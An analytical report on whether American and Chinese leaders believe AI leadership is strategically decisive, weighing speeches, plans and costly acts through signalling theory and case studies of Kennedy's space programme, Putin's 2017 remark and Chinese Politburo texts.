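# Do American and Chinese Leaders Believe That AI Leadership Is Strategically Decisive?

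## What "decisive" can mean, and how a leader's belief can be inferred

American and Chinese leaders often say, in speeches and official plans, that leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) will determine which country is the most powerful. It is less clear whether they believe this, since saying so can help them secure funding or unsettle a rival whatever they privately think.

The risks a state will run over AI depend partly on what its leaders think they stand to gain or lose. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass the best humans in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival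 from doing something that looks harmless, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage.

This reasoning does not require the advantage to be real. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that American AI could provoke extreme preventive action merely because adversaries perceive it as a severe enough threat. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND goes further in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that what decision-makers believe about AGI matters more for deterrence and stability than how fast it is coming or what it will do. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive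 Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, especially if they also expect the first mover's lead to last.

Whether racing looks sensible also depends on what a leader believes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets 3 points; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. The argument depends on the 0, which reflects the loser's domination by the winner. If a country that holds back can catch up later, and so gets 2.5 points (an invented figure), holding back becomes the better response to a rival that races. The paper, which rejects the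 case for racing, makes a similar point. It argues that a race needs a finishing line, which is why there is no GDP race, and that losing is much less frightening if the loser may catch up.

### Three claims in one sentence

An American or Chinese official who says "We must lead in AI" might be making any of three claims. The weak claim is that AI is a top national priority, one among several important technologies. Someone who holds it could say the same of biotechnology. The middle claim is that the country that leads in AI gains a large economic and military advantage, which rivals can still narrow or offset. The strong claim is that the first country to reach some level of AI gains a lasting dominance that others cannot undo.

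Even bold wording can leave unclear how long a leader expects an advantage to last. Some battles are called decisive even though the losers later recovered. Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI will rule the world sounds like the strong claim, but he did not say for how long. "Lead" is also vague. RAND (2026) describes national competition in AI as a pentathlon of five related races, including those to develop AGI, draw military power from AI and adopt it across the economy. A country can be ahead in one and behind in another, so a call for "leadership" does not by itself show which race a leader means.

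### How a lead could pay off

The middle claim rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, one with so many uses that it changes most of an economy, as electricity did. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In older accounts, power shifts to the country that makes a breakthrough and then dominates the new industry, such as textiles or chemicals. Ding focuses on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, and argues that the country that adopts a new technology fastest gains the most, wherever it was invented. Introducing an interview with Ding, The Wire China wrote that leaders fixate on the wrong things in the race to get ahead in AI, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

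Armies face the same problem. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AGI with brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work. Someone would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands of decisions before the swarms were useful in war. An advantage gained this way can be very large, but it takes time, and rivals can use that time. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting that China would put it to better use. A government could reason this way only if it thought a follower could catch up.

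The strong claim requires a technology that speeds up its own improvement, which electricity never did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of the outcome, a "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote him, it is a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a later definition that adds permanence, in which whoever holds the advantage can get its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

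*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls belief in this outcome the dominance doctrine and traces the steps that lead to the outcome. At some point, AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research, and progress no longer depends on human experts. A shortage of compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models) may still limit progress, though AI could ease that shortage by helping to design better chips. A small lead then grows. The leading country applies the same research capacity to weapons and defences until it can easily disarm its opponents, and then it can force them to stop their own AI programmes.

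A simple example, again with invented numbers, shows why the lead should grow. Two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower, so the gap, as a ratio, never widens. But if better AI speeds up research, the first doubling might take six months, the second four and the third two. After a year, the leader has doubled three times and the follower once, which makes the leader four times as capable, though its head start is still six months.

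The case for a decisive advantage therefore depends heavily on AI progress speeding up. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. Rendall and colleagues argue that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are already visible in the AI engineering work that AI coding agents do.

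Fearon argues that even a runaway lead in AI would not lead to dominance over a country with nuclear weapons. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right in an operation that nobody can test beforehand. The defender can use decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or, if missile defences ever became good enough to stop its missiles, smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. He notes that the United States still cannot safely invade North Korea, which has a minuscule economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

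The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. Someone who expects them to fail may agree that the stakes are enormous but deny that the winner would gain anything. A leader's alarm about superintelligence therefore does not by itself amount to endorsing the strong claim. And because informed people disagree about every step of the argument for that claim, we can't assume that a well-briefed leader accepts it.

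### Whose belief counts

In this report, "leaders" means heads of state and the officials who decide with them. In Washington, these are the president, cabinet members and the national security adviser. In Beijing, they are Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. The term excludes other advisers, commissions, legislators and companies. A commission can recommend a crash programme that no president wants, and companies have interests of their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed certain AI rules, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, by saying that they would hurt the United States in the AGI race with China.

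Outsiders easily confuse the views and abilities of a country's citizens and companies with those of its government. DeepMind, a London-based company with an American parent, built AlphaGo, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. According to work that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated this achievement as a sign of American state power, as though the company's abilities were the government's. Readers of Chinese material can make the same mistake about China by assuming that a professor or technology executive speaks for the Politburo.

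A government's views also change when its officials do. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Formal models of signalling usually give a state one fixed character, but real officials come and go, and the aims of those who stay change over time. Patell and Guest are writing about intentions, but beliefs about technology are no more stable, so evidence of one president's view of AI is weak evidence of the next president's view.

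### What words can tell

Cheap talk is a statement that is about as easy to make whether or not it is true, and whether or not the speaker believes it. Most of what leaders say about AI is cheap talk, but it can still be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crisis bargaining in which a threatened state can build arms, look for new allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. In that model, cheap diplomatic statements affect how adversaries see each other's intentions. Hostile words may drive the other side to arm, so a leader who does not mean them has a reason to keep quiet.

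Whether a remark about AI has consequences of that kind depends on the audience. A president who tells technology executives that AI will decide the century may be seeking their investment, and a general who tells a legislature the same thing is probably asking for money. The same claim can be a warning when addressed to a rival. Denying that any race exists can also be tactical, if the speaker hopes the rival will relax its trade restrictions. Remarks are the best evidence of belief when they work against what the speaker wants from the audience, as when a minister who needs to save money tells colleagues that spending on AI cannot wait.

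Officials perform less in private than in public, but they still posture in meetings, and a private remark usually reaches the public through someone who had a reason to pass it on. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with senior national security leaders about how they view AI. Such interviews get closer to private opinion than a speech does, but the interviewers worked for OpenAI, which has a large stake in what governments think about AI, and readers get the answers in the company's summary.

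A leader's statements over time also help show whether a belief is sincere. Leaders who believe something about what AI will do should express the same belief to different audiences, and should revise it when the evidence about AI changes. If a leader calls AI decisive only in the month before a budget vote, the vote explains the claim better than belief does. Steady repetition is limited evidence of belief, because officials repeat slogans whether or not they believe them.

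### What costly acts can tell

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to make other states believe them. Leaders tie hands when they make a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they pay up front, as a state does when it mobilises troops. In the case of AI, a president could tie hands by promising the public that the country would reach AGI first, and a government could sink costs by spending heavily on compute with no other use. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, but he conceded that this leaves a puzzle, because the logic that rules out bluffing does not operate in every real case.

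Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that bluffing can return in a model where a single act both sinks costs and ties hands. Mobilising troops does both, because it costs money whether or not war comes and raises the chance of winning if it does. Similarly, a country that builds data centres spends money but also improves its position, so it has a reason to build them even if its leaders doubt that AI will be decisive.

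CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in 2023, using two further kinds of cost. Installment costs fall in the future, as with a lasting commitment to account for the use of AI chips in data centres. Reducible costs come up front but can be recovered over time. Much AI spending looks reducible. The chips can run ordinary commercial services even if AGI never arrives, so an investor who expected only those services might have bought them anyway. CSET also warns that signals can be noisy, that governments and companies send some unintentionally, and that simultaneous signals may contradict each other.

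Fearon describes leaders who want others to believe them. A leader whose view of AI an outsider is trying to infer may not be sending any message, and acts not meant for an audience are often better evidence. In either case, an act is a costly signal of belief if someone without the belief would be less willing to take it, regardless of how large the sacrifice is. Patell and Guest show how even a large sacrifice can fail this test: a government that planned to dominate its rivals might sacrifice a great deal to appear restrained, because it would gain so much if it succeeded. If leaders with and without a belief would make the same sacrifice, it doesn't help an outsider tell them apart.

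### A worked example

Probability theory gives a way to combine such evidence. The numbers that follow are invented, and describe no real leader.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a certain leader believes the strong claim, and the leader then gives a speech calling AI decisive. Suppose also that 90% of believers would give such a speech in the leader's position, and that 60% of non-believers would too, since it pleases the audience and has no downside. Among 100 such leaders, 27 of the 30 believers and 42 of the 70 non-believers would give the speech. Believers would therefore make up 27 of the 69 speakers, or about 39%, so the speech raises the estimate by about nine points.

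Suppose the leader then does something that requires a sacrifice, and that a believer is three times as likely as a non-believer to do it. The ratio of believers to non-believers rises from 27 to 42 to 81 to 42, and the chance that this leader believes the strong claim rises to about 66%. If the leader instead does something that a non-believer is three times as likely to do, such as trading away a lead in AI for a modest commercial concession, the ratio becomes 27 to 126 and the chance falls to about 18%, which is lower than it was before the speech.

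Ten speeches that repeat the same line are barely better evidence of belief than one. In the example, a leader who believes the line is one and a half times as likely to give such a speech as one who doesn't, so the first speech raises the estimate from 30% to about 39%. Once an office has settled on a line, the same writers put it into the next nine speeches whether or not the leader believes it, so those nine add almost nothing. Counting all ten as independent evidence would wrongly raise the estimate to about 96%. Another speech adds something if the circumstances are different, such as when the audience is hostile or repeating the line has become damaging.

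Motives make belief harder to infer than repetition does. American export controls require a licence to sell advanced chips and chipmaking tools to countries such as China. They reduce American firms' sales, yet an official could support them simply to slow the modernisation of a rival's army. That official would need to believe only the middle claim. The comparison between "believers" and "non-believers" hides this because it groups the middle claim with the weak one.

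Suppose we treat the three claims separately and start with a 30% probability that a leader believes the strong claim (AI leadership brings permanent dominance), 50% for the middle claim (it brings a large advantage) and 20% for the weak claim (AI is one priority among several). Suppose also that the leader would take some expensive step with a probability of 60% under the strong claim, 50% under the middle claim and 10% under the weak claim. If the leader takes the step, the probabilities become 40% for the strong claim, about 56% for the middle claim and about 4% for the weak claim. This evidence nearly rules out a belief that AI is one priority among several, but it does little to distinguish a belief in large advantage from a belief in permanent dominance.

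An act can separate those two only if it would make no sense without the prospect of permanent dominance. Accepting a serious danger of war to stop a rival's AI programme would be one example. If a government has done nothing of the kind, that is evidence against its leaders believing the strong claim. How heavily it counts depends on timing, because the strong claim concerns the first country to reach some level of AI. A leader who believes the claim but thinks that level is twenty years away may, for now, act just like a leader who doesn't believe it.

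## Kennedy on space and Putin on AI

John F. Kennedy said in 1960 that control of space could bring control of the earth, and Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. Taken literally, both statements are close to the strong claim about a single technology. Kennedy later spent billions of dollars on space and taped himself explaining why, so his case is a good check on how much a leader's words and spending reveal about what the leader believes. For Putin, outsiders have only his words and Russia's later actions.

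### Kennedy's claim and Kennedy's money

In October 1960, a month before the presidential election, the trade magazine *Missiles and Rockets* published a statement by Kennedy on space. He warned that the United States was losing a strategic space race and that control of space would be decided in the next decade. He wrote that "if the Soviets control space they can control earth," just as those who controlled the seas had dominated the continents in earlier centuries.

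Kennedy had obvious reasons to say this whether or not he believed it. His opponent, Richard Nixon, was vice president in the administration that had watched the Soviet Union launch the first satellite. Kennedy's advisers thought Nixon was vulnerable on the issue, according to the historian Dwayne Day in NASA's *Background and Analysis*. Two weeks after the magazine statement, Nixon accused Kennedy of using the Soviet lead in space to win votes (*Statement of the Vice President of the United States on Space Exploration*, 1960). The words may also not have been Kennedy's own, since his advisers borrowed material that Edward Welsh, a Senate aide, had developed for a rival candidate, Stuart Symington. Welsh recalled that he also prepared material on defence and space for Kennedy's speeches and articles (*Edward C. Welsh Oral History Interview*, 1964).

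In the same campaign, Kennedy falsely claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in nuclear missiles. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Kennedy received a detailed intelligence briefing on this supposed missile gap in the middle of the campaign. Day doesn't conclude that Kennedy was lying, because the intelligence was still uncertain. He suggests testing this by comparing Kennedy's speeches before and after the briefing to see whether he toned them down.

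Once in office, Kennedy did not at first act as if he thought control of the earth was at stake. When NASA asked for extra money, he approved some for a large rocket but nothing significant for Apollo, the programme to send astronauts to the Moon. In April 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. That spring Kennedy approved a Moon landing by the end of the decade. By November 1962, Apollo was taking up three-quarters of NASA's budget, and budget officials expected it to cost $16.4 billion through 1967.

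Kennedy funded a Moon landing even though his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him in January 1961 that human spaceflight was risky and that the United States should focus on space science, where it was strong, according to American Spacecraft's *The Kennedy Perspective on Space*. A government that wanted to control space for military reasons would have put missiles and reconnaissance satellites first. Kennedy expanded those programmes as well, so he probably did think that space mattered for defence, but landing astronauts on the Moon could serve that purpose only indirectly.

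### The Cabinet Room tape

On 21 November 1962 Kennedy met James Webb, the head of NASA, and other officials to discuss whether to seek roughly $440 million more for that year. The money might bring the first Moon landing forward from October 1967 to May 1967. Kennedy apparently switched on the tape recorder himself, and the public did not learn what he had said until August 2001.

In Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy asks Webb whether the Moon landing is NASA's top priority, and Webb replies that it is one of several. Kennedy disagrees, saying that some of the other programmes could slip by six or nine months and "nothing strategic is gonna happen". He includes communications and weather satellites among the things that can wait. But he says that coming second to the Moon by six months would be very serious for "international political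 reasons".

Webb proposes pre-eminence in space as a broader goal. Kennedy answers that the government has been telling everybody for five years that America is pre-eminent, and that nobody believes it. He says Apollo is wrecking the budget, and that the only justification for doing it on this schedule and in this way is to beat the Soviets after starting behind them. Otherwise, he says, the country shouldn't be spending this kind of money, "because I'm not that interested in space".

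This is hard to reconcile with the 1960 statement. If the Soviets could control the earth by controlling space, a nine-month delay to American satellites might well be a strategic problem, and the Moon would matter less than whatever was in orbit. In the meeting, it was Webb who argued from national power, speaking of the advanced technology on which military power would rest. After Kennedy left, Webb told the budget director, David Bell, that the rest of the programme might be even more urgent for national power than the landing. Bell had doubted whether the president could make the formal finding of national security that would let NASA start spending the extra money at once.

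Shortly before his famous line on the tape, Kennedy says the United States is spending so heavily on space because of "the defense implications" and because the Soviet Union has made space "a test of the system". The tape therefore does not show that he saw no military value in space. Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* interprets the line more narrowly, to mean mainly that Kennedy had little interest in space science. That fits the conversation, since he and Webb were arguing about whether scientific work unrelated to the landing could wait.

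Kennedy was also bargaining with Webb, whose agency's costs were rising, so he had a reason to sound indifferent to Webb's other projects. After the president left, Bell remarked that he had partly been talking about "what we can say about it". So even in this private meeting, some of the discussion was about what to say publicly.

Less than a year later, Kennedy was looking for a military reason to add. On a tape from September 1963 that the JFK Library released in 2011, he asks Webb why they should "spend that kind of dough" to put a man on the Moon. He says they have to wrap a military use around the spending, because otherwise it looks like a stunt. The Moon programme was by then two years old, but a historian with only the public speeches could easily have mistaken such a military rationale for the original motive.

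Kennedy never sought the extra money after the 1962 meeting, but this is weak evidence about whether he cared about winning by six months. Webb had told him that the money would probably save little or no time, so he would have had good reason not to seek it either way.

Kennedy also offered to share the moon landing with the Soviet Union. Ten days after announcing the landing goal, he discussed a joint mission with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna, and he proposed one again at the United Nations in September 1963. Day thinks that Kennedy was quietly looking for ways out of his commitment. Someone who expected control of space to bring control of the earth would hardly make such an offer sincerely. But an offer like this carries little risk when the other side is likely to refuse it. *The Kennedy Perspective on Space* argues that Kennedy's earlier overtures, in January 1961,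 made him look like a statesman, and that he knew Khrushchev was unlikely to accept them.

Kennedy wanted to reach the Moon first and spent an enormous amount to do it. But he mostly hoped to win prestige, and a president who cared about prestige would build Apollo at least as readily as one who believed that space gave control of the earth. So while Apollo is strong evidence that he wanted to win, it is weak evidence that he believed the reason he gave in 1960. Spending on AI can mislead in the same way. A president might spend heavily on it because the world treats AI as a test of the American and Chinese systems, without expecting the winner to dominate anyone.

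### Putin's lesson for schoolchildren

Putin made his remark on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, in a televised lesson in the Yaroslavl region. Organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives his opening remarks, in which he does not mention AI. He encourages the students to choose their professions early and tells them that Russia needs new advances to keep its sovereignty. The promising fields he lists include space exploration, energy, transport, biology, cognitive science and medicine.

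Later in the lesson, Putin called AI the future of all humankind, with colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. He then said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The sentence reached many English-speaking readers through RT, a Russian state-funded news outlet. Meyer (2017) quoted it from RT in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*.

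People who repeat that sentence usually leave out the rest of Putin's remarks. AAP's *Putin: Leader in AI will rule world* (2017) also reported that he called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how. GantNews reported that he compared this to how Russia already shares its nuclear technology. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a country whose drones lost would have to surrender.

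Putin's warning about monopoly makes sense only if somebody might get one, so it brings his remark closer to the strong claim. But he seems to have thought that other countries could prevent it. His promise to share AI is poor evidence of what he believed. Russia was not ahead in AI, so he gave up nothing by making the promise, and Russia's nuclear exports are reactors rather than warheads. His forecast about drones fits the middle claim, because it describes how a technological lead could win a war. But it leaves out nuclear weapons, which a country like Russia would still have after losing its drones.

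Putin's remark was cheap talk by the standards of the previous section. He was speaking to teenagers about their careers, which gave him good reason to exaggerate and no reason to be precise.

### What Russia did next

Russia's national AI strategy followed in a presidential decree in October 2019. Bryzgalina's Moscow State University lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence in Education*, quote its social policy aims of improving healthcare, education and public services, and making those services less expensive to provide. These are the goals of a country that wants to use AI widely, though they don't rule out military aims elsewhere.

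In November 2023 Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that he would soon approve a more ambitious strategy. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* described plans to spend more on supercomputers and education, with a focus on generative AI. Two years later he said the growth of nuclear energy would let Russia steadily expand its computing power for AI, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. At the same event he saw assistants built on GigaChat, a language model from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and Alice AI, from the technology company Yandex. Russia has its own models, but the United States and China lead the field.

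Putin's language has also changed. In 2017 he warned against anyone gaining a monopoly. By 2023, as AP reported, he was complaining that foreign systems might dominate inside Russia and that models trained on Western data reflected Western ethics. He called for "sovereign" Russian AI at the Valdai forum in November 2024. According to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new 'patriotic' lesson for high schoolers* (2024), the Education Ministry then changed that term's civics lessons so that pupils could study his remarks. Sputnik's *Russia Cannot be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks, It's Matter of Sovereignty* (2025) quoted him ruling out "a critical dependence" on foreign models.

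In April 2026 Putin ordered a national plan for deploying AI. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) reported that he tied AI to Russia's competitiveness and technological independence. He made a similar argument in his speech to the AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026. Shilova's *Putin Speaks at the AI Journey Conference* (2026) reported that he proposed updating the national strategy to run until 2036. According to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), he aims to spread AI through the whole economy and people's daily lives.

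In that speech, according to RIA Novosti's *AI Has Reached a Qualitatively Different Level of Autonomy* (2026), Putin also told the conference that AI now operated with a new degree of independence. In the reported parts of the speech, he stressed adoption and national control. Someone who sincerely believed in a winner-takes-all race might instead have responded to AI's progress by stressing how little time remained to win it.

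This emphasis on sovereignty is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Putin's 2017 sentence. If the leader in AI will rule the world, a second-rate Russian model offers Russia little protection. Building one makes more sense if a country that trails in AI can still run its own affairs, as the middle claim allows. Putin may never have meant the sentence literally, or he may have meant it and since settled for sovereignty as the only goal Russia can achieve.

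### Could a weak competitor believe it anyway?

A defender of the literal reading can reply that Russia's modest record in AI doesn't show what Putin believes, because a leader may be convinced that AI will decide everything and still lack the money, chips and engineers to do much about it.

This reply is largely right, as a variant of the earlier worked example shows, again with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a leader holds the strong claim. In a country with few resources, perhaps 80% of believers and 95% of non-believers would achieve little in AI, so seeing little achieved lowers the estimate only to about 27%. In a country that could afford a huge programme, perhaps 20% of believers and 80% of non-believers would achieve little, so the same observation lowers it to about 10%. We could therefore infer much more from inaction by Washington or Beijing than from inaction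 by Moscow.

The reply is weaker where Putin had a choice. The Express Tribune reported in 2023 that the war in Ukraine had set back Russia's AI efforts because many specialists had left the country and Western sanctions had hindered high-tech imports. A leader who thought that AI would settle who rules the world should have been reluctant to accept that setback. But Putin may not have foreseen it, or he may have decided that Russia was too far behind for it to matter, so the war is only weak evidence against the literal reading.

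A weak country that feared domination could also try to stop the leading countries from racing, which costs much less than catching up. But in the Valdai remarks that went into the school lesson, Putin said that AI is impossible to ban. He may have meant only that nobody could enforce a ban. Still, a leader who expected the winner to rule his country would have a strong reason to seek some limit, and Putin's best-known statements on AI are mostly about keeping up.

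### How the remark became evidence of a race

The first English reports differed over what Putin had claimed. Meyer paraphrased him as saying that control of AI would be crucial to global power, which is compatible with the middle claim. AAP reported him as saying that whoever reached a breakthrough in AI would come to dominate the world. Putin had spoken only of becoming the leader, so the word "breakthrough" made his remark sound more like the strong claim. Meyer noted at the time that some outlets went further and treated the remark as a plan for Russia to take over the world.

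Putin made the remark in a talk about choosing a career, but American commentators quickly connected it to arms and war. East-West Digital News' *Putin to Russian students* paired the quotation with comments by the American analyst Gregory Allen on Russia's military robots and its Defence Ministry's plans for 2025. Within days Elon Musk wrote that national competition for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, later quoted the sentence in its work on AI and national security.

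Putin's remark that AI will decide who rules the world probably spread because it sounded like a warning coming from an adversary, whereas an American who says the same thing may seem to be asking for money. But treating the remark as evidence of a race requires assuming that Putin meant it, that Russia would act on it, and that the governments actually leading in AI agree with him. Russia's record gives little reason to think it would act on the remark, and what Putin told Russian schoolchildren doesn't show what those other governments believe.

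American officials who quote Putin may not agree with him either. They might think he is wrong about what AI can do but worry about how he will act on his belief, or they might just want a memorable opening for a speech. Putin also does not speak for China's leaders, who could hold any of the three claims without having heard of the Yaroslavl lesson.

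## What Chinese leaders have said

China's leaders usually speak about AI in carefully drafted texts, and none of the main ones goes as far as Putin, who told schoolchildren that AI would decide who rules the world. In a *Forum* on Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech, published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that his richest earlier remarks on AI came from Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. The other main sources are plans, which tell officials across the country what to work on. Such texts are good evidence of the leadership's agreed line, but weaker evidence of what Xi or anyone else privately thinks.

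### The 2017 plan

In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. It wants China to build a "first-mover advantage" and sets goals for three dates.

| By | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
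|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications, and the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The planners expected AI-related industries to be ten times as large as the AI industry itself by 2030. They were counting mostly on AI spreading through the economy, which is how Jeffrey Ding says general-purpose technologies produce their benefits.

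The council's language on national security is forceful but general. It says other developed countries treat AI as a way to become more competitive and protect their security, and it wants China to seize the initiative too. It also says AI should strengthen national defence and that military and civilian researchers should share their results. Within China, it expects AI to detect changes in public psychology early and so help the authorities keep society stable.

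All this supports the middle claim. "First-mover advantage" comes closest to the strong claim, but people use that phrase for any head start in a market, and the council does not suggest that the advantage would be permanent. The council also admits that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, yet it planned for China to lead by 2030. The planners therefore assumed that a country could start behind in AI and overtake the leader. Their schedule is compatible with the strong claim only if they expected nobody to reach the decisive level of AI before China caught up.

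### Xi at the Politburo

Xi has led two Politburo study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. At these meetings, an expert lectures the members, they discuss the subject, and Xi gives a speech. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the first session's readout cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote that leaders also use the sessions to send signals to lower officials, build consensus and improve their own image. A readout is therefore partly an instruction to officials, so Xi has more reason to choose his words carefully than a politician who is only trying to impress an audience.

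In 2018 Xi said that AI was profoundly influencing the structure of international politics and economics. He called it a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology, and he spoke of its "lead goose" effect, meaning that it would pull other technologies and industries along behind it. He urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of research, but he also wanted AI used in education, healthcare, housing, elder care and domestic service. His remark about gaining the initiative is the middle claim again, because a country that gains the initiative still has to keep competing.

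By April 2025, AI had changed enormously and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model comparable to leading American ones, but Xi's language had changed much less. In CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the official readout, he again calls AI a strategic technology that is leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. He wants China to master high-end chips and basic software, and to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

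Helen Toner of CSET, writing in an earlier DigiChina *Forum*, found no mention of large language models, AI agents, AGI or superintelligence in the readout of the session. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, worked on computer vision and pattern recognition rather than on the kinds of AI that were then booming. Toner inferred that the Politburo did not want to put the newer topics at the centre of a public text, but she thought this might or might not reflect the members' own thinking.

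One line from the session can sound like the strong claim in English. CSET translates Xi as telling China to "seize this critical moment and win superiority" in AI. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, translates the same words as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), and elsewhere in the article as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". The Chinese phrase is 占领先机、赢得优势. 先机 combines the characters for "first" and "opportunity" and means a chance to act before others do, and 优势 is the ordinary word for an advantage. Xi was telling officials to get ahead, but he did not say how long the lead would last or what it would settle. The word "decisive" in one translation is therefore weak evidence that he was making the strong claim.

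In the same DigiChina discussion, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute saw more in the session than Toner did. He wrote that China's leaders increasingly sensed that the United States meant to race to AGI, gain a decisive strategic advantage over China and use it. He read Xi's call for Chinese chips and software as a direct response to a threat that the leadership probably considers existential. If Triolo is right, Xi's belief that Americans hold the strong claim might be enough to make him act much as if he held it himself. But American chip restrictions give even a leader who expects AI only to improve factories a good reason to want Chinese chips, so Xi's call for self-reliance fits the middle claim just as well.

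### The two meanings of 通用人工智能

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. Of Chinese leaders' statements, this one seems to show most directly that they want AGI. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an anonymous piece that discusses the wording through an invented debate between a Believer, who thinks that China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. Both accept that this was the first time China's top leaders had used the term.

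The term combines 通用, "general" or "for general use", with 人工智能, "AI". Chinese writers use it in two ways. It is the usual translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that can do many kinds of task rather than only recognise faces or play Go. ChatGPT was already general-purpose in that sense, so the Politburo may have been asking for nothing more advanced than good Chinese chatbots.

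Both uses of 通用 occur in official Chinese projects. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry, works on agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is close to AGI in the English sense. In June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to plan for both 通用 large models and large models for particular industries, where 通用 plainly means "general-purpose". Johnson treats both cases as part of China's pursuit of AGI, although only the first clearly is.

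Party newspapers give the best clue to what the Politburo meant, because state media usually publish articles clarifying important announcements. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk points to a *People's Daily* opinion article from a couple of months after the meeting. The article referred to the Politburo's words, explained the difference between specialised and general-purpose AI, and described the general-purpose kind as still in its "early stages". In a funding round, the industry ministry grouped general-purpose AI with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

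The Believer replies that almost everyone was talking about AGI in spring 2023, so Politburo members must at least have discussed AI with human-level intelligence. They may well have, but they could have decided that it was far away, or that Chinese companies should pursue it for ordinary commercial reasons. The wording from April 2023 shows that AI was a priority, which is the weak claim, but it does little to support a stronger one.

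### "Commanding heights" and other slogans

Another expression that sounds decisive in English is 制高点, or "commanding heights", a military term for ground from which an army can control the land below. In its 2017 plan, the State Council wants China to occupy the commanding heights of AI technology. The use of this term does not necessarily mean that Chinese leaders see AI as the one position from which a country can control everything else.

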